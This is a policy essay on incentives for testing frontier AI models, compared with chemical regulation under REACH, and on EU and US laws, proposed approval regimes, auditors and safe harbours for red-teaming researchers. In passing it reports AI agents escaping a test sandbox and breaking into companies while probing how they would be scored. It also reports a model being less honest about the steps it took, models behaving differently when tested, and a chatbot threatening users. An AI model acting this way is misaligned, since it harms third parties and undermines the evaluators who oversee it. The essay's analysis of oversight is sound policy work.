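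All of these are allegations, and little of the material behind them comes from capability evaluations. The families rely on OpenAI's monitoring of a user, the states on an incident, and the non-profits mostly on public statements. A developer that has publicly warned about its technology can hardly claim ignorance because it skipped a test. But an evaluation might prove that a particular model could help someone make a weapon, which a general warning does not.

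### What a bad result costs

A bad result can also trigger expensive safeguards under the developer's own policy, or under laws that require evaluation. Anthropic's policy ties the strength of its safeguards to what its evaluators find. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 they found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, and that the company released the model with stricter protections. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026).

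Buyers may not reward the developer for this caution. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that customers who cannot judge how risky a system is will not pay more for a safer one. Chemical makers have the same problem when buyers cannot judge how hazardous a product is.

However, a developer that gets a bad result can often add safeguards and keep selling, while the firm in the worked example had to withdraw its chemical. If safeguards cost 5 and prevent all the harm, and the other figures are unchanged, a developer that tests expects to earn 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 − 2 = 17.5. It still does better by not testing, which yields 19.5, if victims recover damages only 5 per cent of the time. But it will test once that chance is above 25 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the chemical firm. Even at 5 per cent, it will test if the results are worth more than 2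 to it for some other purpose.

### Reasons to test that chemical makers lack

Many evaluations also serve a commercial purpose, because developers sell capability. The skill that lets a model find flaws in a customer's software also lets it attack someone else's, so testing for the danger partly tests the product too. A rat study rarely gives a chemical maker anything to advertise. This incentive is weaker for tests related to biological weapons, since few customers want the most dangerous abilities, but a developer may still gain from a reputation for frankness. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that talking about existential risk has set Anthropic apart from its competitors and helped it recruit.

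Developers also publish far more than the lawyers' advice would suggest. Anthropic releases every model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and its first separate Risk Report runs to more than 100 pages. The reports contain bad news. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reads OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra as a sign that things are going badly wrong, but still welcomes the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misbehaving models. Developers choose what goes into these documents, so a long report may still be incomplete. They can also have good reasons to leave things out. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that the methods evaluators use to bring out a dangerous ability could help someone else do the same.

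Harm from AI may also be easier to trace than a cancer that appears decades after exposure. Chat logs can show what a model told an attacker, and OpenAI publicly attributed the July 2026 break-in to its own agents about a week after the victim disclosed it. But tracing does not always work. The research lab Transluce studied attempts to hack a Canadian government website and would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics matched. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that a model's independence can also obscure who caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it. If people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no logs. The chance of recovery could therefore be well above 0.25 for a cyberattack on a large company, and well below it for an attack planned with a downloaded model.

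Liability also deters developers less when the damages would exceed what they could pay. According to Platkin LLP's complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

For smaller harms, the threat of damages can encourage safer practice, which is the usual view of tort law and the one Lawfare takes. Testing can be a defence under a negligence rule. Noema expects that a developer that runs all the standard evaluations would probably not be liable if someone later got around its safeguards. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) suggests that putting a high-stakes system into use without any validation could be evidence of recklessness. Developers therefore have a reason to run the tests their competitors run, but little reason to do more. Wagner's minimum test would have had the same effect on chemical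 companies.

### Evidence of shortened and unpublished tests

Little direct evidence shows that AI developers practice strategic ignorance. There appears to be no public case of a developer skipping an evaluation for fear of what a court or regulator would do with the result. The known cases of skipped evaluations mostly involve haste.

The best-known allegation that competition led a developer to cut testing short concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida's attorney general alleges that the company evaluated it for one week instead of several months so that it could launch a day before Google's rival product, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, overruled staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Private plaintiffs make similar claims and contrast that week with the months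 OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Both the attorney general and the private plaintiffs say that OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Insiders have raised similar concerns. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company for sprinting from one launch to the next, according to The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Anthropic has also warned investors that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback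 from runaway AI*.

The evidence that companies withhold bad news is somewhat better. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Both cases resemble DuPont's silence about PFOA more than a decision not to find out, because the company already had the information.

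Developers who skip tests to avoid learning about risks would leave little evidence of that motive, so a lack of evidence proves little. But if developers skip tests mainly because they want to launch before their competitors, protecting test results from lawsuits would not help much.

### Treating a model as dangerous until tests clear it

Some developers require themselves to treat a model as having a dangerous capability if they cannot rule it out, so uncertainty about a model can burden them with extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels, "High" and "Critical", each with its own safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definite proof that the system could help a novice do severe harm. In February 2026 it treated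 GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

The company went further with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model was Critical for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported. The stricter controls applied for more than three weeks before OpenAI firmly classified the model as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began a limited release of a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

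The rule works as a penalty default, because uncertainty counts against the developer until it produces evidence. The table shows what the developer expects to earn, still assuming that safeguards cost 5 and prevent all the harm.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Sell untested, no rule | Sell untested with safeguards, as the rule requires | Test, and add safeguards only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
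| 10% | 19.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 17.5 | 15 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 15.5 | 15 | 13.5 |

Without the rule, the developer always gains 2 by not testing. With it, the developer tests unless it thinks the chance of danger is above 60 per cent, in which case it accepts the safeguards without paying for a test. That choice is also better for society if the safeguards work. Unlike Wagner's presumption, the rule takes effect before anyone gets hurt, and it does not depend on victims proving causation or on the developer being able to pay damages.

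The main weakness of a developer's own testing policy is that the developer can change it. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before training a model at one risk level, it would define the next level and tests to give warning of it. By the time it released Claude Opus 4, it had replaced that promise with a less specific one. *Obsolete* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The developer also decides what evidence is enough to rule out a capability. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

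A stricter version would take that decision away from the developer. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations for outside experts to review. A developer that could not justify its assumptions would have to stop development, even if its tests had found nothing. Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their proposal might halt most frontier development. If testing could not prevent that halt, the proposal would no longer encourage developers to test.

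### How evaluation differs from toxicology

A chemical company can escape a presumption or register a product by running tests from a published list. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the OECD screening battery, so each chooses which dangers to look for and which tests to run. Anthropic, for example, assesses cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluation as "nascent" and notes that developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after release.

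Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual method. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer tasks that require similar skills, and try to get the model to do them. A clean result is reassuring only if three things are true:

- The evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the substitute task would also fail at the real one.
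- The evaluators have brought out the best performance the model is capable of.

The third condition has no close parallel in toxicology, because a model's test results depend on the instructions and tools evaluators give it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators can compensate by testing a version without safety training, much as toxicologists use high doses. This works better for misuse by people, whose methods evaluators can try to match, than for actions a model might take on its own that nobody has thought of.

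Test results for AI models also go out of date, because developers keep training the models and connecting them to new tools, whereas a solvent's toxicity stays the same. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that evidence of a model's limits has to allow for such changes. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

These differences make it easier to avoid bad news without openly refusing to test. Suppose a developer bound by the "cannot rule out" rule spends 0.5 on a superficial evaluation, finds nothing, and declares its model safe. It then sells without safeguards and expects to earn 19, compared with 17.5 from honest testing. A firm that sent ECHA an uninformative dossier earned the same 19. An outsider would find the weak evaluation harder to recognise than the weak dossier, because there is no standard to compare the evaluation with.

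### Tests that caused harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would be scored. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had warned three years earlier that a badly managed test of a dangerous ability could itself do harm.

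Two OpenAI employees complained months before the break-in that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to meet the release date, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, but did not name them. KTVU reports that the company found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. This is evidence against strategic ignorance, since Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, although it did so only after OpenAI's disclosure had drawn attention to the problem. On 5 August Meta disclosed a similar incident, which it blamed on a misconfigured test.

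Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and has since resumed them. OpenAI said in September that it would continue training only once it had better safeguards, including live monitoring and test environments strong enough to contain its models, according to Mother Jones. After its stock market debut in November, Anthropic also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security.

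These incidents give AI developers a reason to avoid testing. Chemical companies hardly have this reason, because a rat study rarely injures anyone outside the laboratory. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. If better containment and the risk of such claims raised the cost of the test in the example from 2 to 4, a developer that put the chance of danger at 10 per cent would earn 15.5 by testing. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, it would still test, but would earn only 0.5 more than by not testing. Without the rule, it would earn 4 more by not testing.

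## Making the release of frontier AI depend on evaluation evidence

A developer that writes its own testing policy can relax it when the tests become inconvenient. Legislators in Europe and several American states have therefore put some testing and reporting duties into law. The history of REACH suggests judging these duties by who must test, what standard the tests must meet, who checks the results, and whether anyone can keep the product off the market. The AI laws are weakest on the last point, because neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model.

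### The EU's duties for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models only to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The European Commission can also designate other models. The compute threshold works much like the tonnage bands in REACH, because a company knows its figure without testing its product.

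Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect it against cyberattacks

These duties have applied since August 2025. REACH lists the tests a company must run, but the AI Act refers to standardised protocols without naming any. A Code of Practice drawn up by independent experts for the Commission in 2025 provides some of the missing detail. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework and to evaluate their models for four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They normally bring in outside evaluators and send the Commission's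 AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The AI Act requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Even under the code, developers largely choose their own tests and decide how much effort to put into bringing out dangerous abilities. The Commission must keep trade secrets in the developers' reports confidential. In the High Production Volume Challenge, outsiders could at least comment on the companies' test plans.

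Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission normally uses these powers after release. A developer can submit its report and start selling without waiting for an answer, whereas a company that registers a chemical has to wait for ECHA to check that its dossier is complete. But the Commission's powers after release look stronger than ECHA's, because the Commission can act directly against a model instead of relying on national authorities.

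### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

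SB 53 does not specify any tests, and no official has to approve a developer's framework. It mainly makes developers' own promises enforceable. This is useful because Anthropic was free to replace its 2023 promise about defining the next risk level before training. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a company promises a month of testing and stops after three weeks, it breaks the law, but a violation would be hard to prove if it had promised only adequate testing.

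The law also requires developers to publish results but doesn't require them to run any particular test. Matthews and Postlewaite's model suggests that this combination can discourage testing. The effect is probably small for companies that already publish long system cards, but it could influence which new tests they add.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, which California's law does not.

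A bill in Utah, HB 286, would also have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

### Voluntary testing and outside evaluators

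The federal government has so far relied on voluntary testing. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

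The agencies finished the details in August, but the White House had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. But if the threshold is secret too, outsiders cannot tell which models a developer should have submitted.

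On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore approve weak controls if they worked as the company intended.

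The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The High Production Volume Challenge was voluntary too, but it had a list of chemicals and a standard set of tests, so Denison could count what the companies had delivered. Nobody could make a similar count under the accord. Its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps", but that is a much vaguer threat than EPA's promise to order tests on unsponsored chemicals, which EPA mostly failed to keep.

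Earlier in September, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a company runs its tests, including the ones it leaves out of its published reports. This would make it harder to hide bad results or present a superficial test as thorough. But the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes what they find. Independent testing groups such as METR and Transluce already "survive on whatever access they can negotiate", according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

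OpenAI also said in September that developers should have to present a safety case before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The requirement would move the check from release to training, when the developer has to predict what the next model will be able to do.

Barnett and Thiergart explain that evaluators try to predict a dangerous ability by looking for simpler "precursor" abilities that should appear before it, and stop training if they find them. This assumes that the precursor does come first, and that the gap is long enough for someone to notice it. They argue that neither assumption can be rigorously justified at present, because the two abilities might appear together.

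A safety case therefore resembles read-across under REACH, and is just as slow to review. A developer that reviews its own safety case has much the same freedom as a company that writes its own read-across and expects nobody to check it.

### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

Congress could make some of these duties binding nationally, but it might also override the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of an AI bill. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July.

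The June draft would make large developers publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they follow it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Before releasing a model, developers would have to publish the risks they had assessed, their findings and their response. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, which is far more than ECHA gets from a dossier. But they would check a developer against its own plan, so the quality of the tests would again depend on what the developer had promised.

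The table compares the main federal proposals. None has become law, and three of them are outlines rather than introduced bills.

| Proposal | Evidence | Who checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer's risk assessments and model card | Licensed private auditors | Commerce Secretary can suspend it if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Developer's safety framework | Outside reviewers | Emergency order against a serious and immediate danger |
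| Senator Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Proof that the developer meets federal safeguards | Government and independent experts | Audit has to come before release |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Results of a government testing programme | Department of Energy | No release until the model meets safety criteria |
| National AI Charter Act outline, October 2026 | Demonstration of safety in an isolated government facility | New charter authority | High-risk systems need approval before release |
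| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Rules still to come | New federal department | Advanced development stops until the department is ready |

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office has said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but he thought its effect on state law made it harmful overall.

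Both sides have a reasonable concern. Industry representatives want one national standard because a company operating in fifty states may face fifty definitions of the same product. Fiefia objects that the bill would stop states from responding to new dangers for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum would meet much of his concern, although companies would still have to follow any stricter state rules.

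Federal policy has moved towards a minimum of that kind since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. A sponsor of the SAFE AI Act says it would also be "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the new members do not take their seats until January 2027, and President Trump can veto whatever they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for a frontier safety law but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

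Unlike approval, the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline would require the government to find an imminent or immediate danger before it could stop a model. That finding requires evidence, so a developer that has run few tests is harder to stop. EPA faced the same problem whenever it had to show that an untested chemical might be dangerous.

### Proposals for approval before release

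Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), proposed three steps: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply. They discussed licensing as one way to do this. They also wanted developers to assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, and monitor for new dangers after release.

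Among American bills that have been introduced, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to "no data, no market". A developer whose system used more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit it to a Department of Energy programme, and could not release it until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that the department would also have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing.

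In June 2026, OpenAI called for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the most powerful models before release. Representative Pramila Jayapal's more ambitious charter proposal would make AI companies renew their right to operate every ten years. The European Commission planned a similar ten-year limit on REACH registrations but dropped it. Ten years is a very long time for AI companies, but Jayapal would also require approval for each high-risk system.

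Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) examined whether the approval process for medicines would suit frontier models. They doubted that simply copying it would work. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since developers keep changing models and other companies build on them. Nobody can list all the harms in advance, and a model can harm people who don't use it. They thought that better tests and experience with lighter rules might make approval more practical later.

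### Whether the tests are good enough

An approval rule needs tests whose results justify approval. The OECD had agreed on its screening battery well before REACH made the sale of chemicals depend on data. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposal depend on methods that "do not yet exist". Without such methods, a regulator might approve models on poor evidence or refuse almost all of them.

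Barnett and Thiergart would accept many refusals to allow release. They think evaluations are still worth running, but that a developer should not use them to claim a model is safe unless it can justify the assumptions behind the evaluations. They see no current way to justify those assumptions for a model acting on its own.

An imperfect test can still be worth having, but its benefit depends on how long the review takes. In the worked example, suppose a model earns its 20, and causes any harm, evenly over a year, after which a successor replaces it. As before, safeguards cost 5 and prevent all the harm. Without a test, society gains 10. The table shows what society gains if every model has to pass a test that costs 2.

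| Time in review | Test finds every dangerous model | Test finds half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| 30 days | 15.9 | 11.5 |
| 90 days | 12.7 | 9.1 |

A 30-day review is worthwhile even if it misses half the dangerous models, but a 90-day review that misses half is worse than no review. A 90-day delay would cost a chemical that sells for ten years only about a fortieth of its profit. Delay is therefore a much more serious objection to testing AI than it was to testing chemicals.

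That conclusion depends on the size of the harm. If a dangerous model caused 300 units of harm instead of 100, releasing models untested would leave society 10 units worse off. A 90-day review that found only half the dangerous models would leave society about 1.6 units better off. The FRONTIER draft covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, and for harms on that scale a delay of a few months could well be justified.

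### Staff, large firms and political pressure

A regulator also needs people who can judge the tests. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is harsher and would stop advanced development until its new department was fully staffed and had set its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Developers would therefore have a strong reason to support the department's budget, but Congress could prolong the halt by refusing to pay for staff.

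An AI regulator would have a more manageable workload than ECHA, which has checked less than a quarter of its registrations. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the regulator could examine every major release. It would still have to compete with the companies it regulated for specialists, and licensing private auditors might help. The Washington Examiner article argues that licensing them would draw money and talent into inventing new tests. However, developers would pay the auditors, who might hesitate to fail a client.

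Approval might also protect large firms from competition. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI supports compulsory testing for business reasons as well as safety, because testing could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. REACH imposed a heavy burden on small producers. Limiting the testing duty to firms with more than $500 million in revenue would remove most of the equivalent burden on small AI developers. But it would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model, and the threshold in REACH has a similar weakness. The case for checking before release is strongest for models that people can download, because developers cannot withdraw copies that others already have.

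A government that can withhold approval can use that power against companies it dislikes. A Cato Institute analyst raised this concern even about the voluntary order, in comments to The Register quoted by Tom's Hardware. The Defense Department had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company sued. Published criteria and a right to appeal would limit this danger, as they do for EPA's test orders. The classified threshold in the June order makes these safeguards harder to apply.

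### Models used before release

A rule that applies only at release does not cover models that a company uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing a test, so a ban on selling untested models would not have stopped them. Requiring approval could even increase the risk from internal use if long reviews led developers to use their best models internally for longer.

REACH covers part of the equivalent problem for chemicals, because a company must register a chemical before making it in quantity as well as before selling it. The EU AI Act is less clear about models used before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says that the Act does not cover models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Yet the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that an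 exception for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. If an unreleased model writes most of its developer's code, the developer might argue that the model is still in development, while the Commission might answer that it is already in service.

American law and proposals go somewhat further. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would cover development and internal use as well as release. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

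### Poor evaluations and the penalties for them

REACH shows that a duty to file data produces poor files when nobody checks their quality. AI developers have a similar incentive to evaluate their models superficially. In the worked example, a developer that releases a model without safeguards after a superficial evaluation earns 20, minus 0.5 for the evaluation and an expected 0.5 in damages, which leaves 19. If it tests properly, it pays 2 for the test and an average of 0.5 for safeguards, which leaves 17.5. The expected penalty for a poor evaluation therefore has to exceed 1.5 to make proper testing more profitable.

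The table shows how this applies to the Commission's powers, for a developer with an assumed worldwide turnover of 60, three times what it earns from the model.

| What happens if the regulator catches a poor evaluation | Loss to the developer | Chance of getting caught needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Order to evaluate the model properly | 2 | 75% |
| Maximum fine of 3% of turnover | 1.8 | 83% |
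| Both | 3.8 | 39% |
| Withdrawal of the model halfway through its life | 9.75 | 15% |

As with chemicals, the threat of losing access to the market deters companies far more than an order to do the missing work. But an AI regulator with only a few dozen models to examine could inspect them all. Even the weaker penalties would then be effective, if the regulator could recognise a poor evaluation without an agreed list of tests.

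A regulator would also have to work much faster than ECHA, which gives some companies years to deliver missing studies. A developer would have replaced its model long before then. Sharing data would help less than it does for chemicals, because each developer's model is different and needs its own evaluation, but developers could share the cost of designing and validating the tests.

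## Safe harbours, presumptions and mandates compared for AI evaluation

A regulator that cannot recognise a poor evaluation could leave that judgement to private auditors, and use the threat of lawsuits to make developers hire them. California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind, but legislators removed almost everything that would have affected lawsuits before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The same day, he signed AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

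### The defence that SB 813 lost

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have protected the developer, and any company using the product, against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, the group Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

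The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, her family could sue neither that company nor the software's developer. The proposed law was meant to reward testing but, according to the analysis, it would also have given companies using a certified product a reason "not to examine" its dangers, because only proof of intent could make them liable.

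It could also have discouraged developers from testing properly. In the worked example, where safeguards cost 5 and prevent all the harm, a developer that tests expects to earn 17.5. Suppose victims have an even chance of recovering damages, as they might after a cyberattack traceable through logs. Selling an untested model then earns 15, so the developer tests. If it could buy immunity from a lenient certifier for 0.5, it would earn 19.5 without learning anything about its model, and society's gain would fall from 17.5 to 9.5. Where victims recover damages only 5 per cent of the time, immunity is worth just 0.5 to the developer, too little to pay for a demanding certificate.

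Supporters of the bill argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies, while independent experts could keep revising their standards. The attorney general could also have removed a certifier whose approved model caused significant harm. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the bill's predictability but urged caution about who does the certifying. The Consumer Attorneys of California made the best objection, pointing out that courts already let a company argue that it met a sound industry standard, so immunity would have mattered mostly when the standard was poor.

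In April 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Wagner's presumption would have penalised firms that did not test, whereas this one only helped developers that obtained a certificate. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) suggest that McNerney removed the presumption in January 2026, when he rewrote the bill around a new state commission, which was later dropped too.

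### What California enacted

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the developers they assess a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

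Under the one remaining sentence about lawsuits, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm from an AI system. McNerney accepted this clause in July 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The clause probably changes little, because a court could have considered such an audit anyway. It is also unclear which audits qualify. The commission would have written standards for the audits themselves, but the agency only has to identify existing standards while it sets criteria for auditors.

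The public may not learn much from the audits. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and any changes in its governance and funding, but need not report its findings. The 2025 version would have required a summary of certification results.

From January 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling or conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as a review of the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. That definition might not include a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Auditors may not seek a job with the developer during an audit, though an earlier version would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards.

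The best argument for the two laws is that they make a later mandate easier to introduce. Legislators wrote independent audits into several earlier bills, including SB 53, and then removed them. Trade associations objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors independent. With a register of qualified auditors, California could later require audits with less risk that they would be worthless. For now, neither law penalises a developer for skipping an evaluation.

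### Protecting outside researchers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, propose a safe harbour that would protect researchers from AI developers. Developers would get no protection from their own test results. At the time, leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into the most sensitive flaws, and companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning. Some researchers therefore delayed their work, chose less sensitive subjects or shared findings only with close contacts. This account is based on the authors' experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so it does not show how common the problem was.

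The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company would promise legal protection to people who test its released models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The technical part would protect these testers' accounts, either by letting universities or non-profits decide who qualifies or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Letting outside bodies choose would reduce favouritism, because a company's own access programme can favour researchers who share the company's views.

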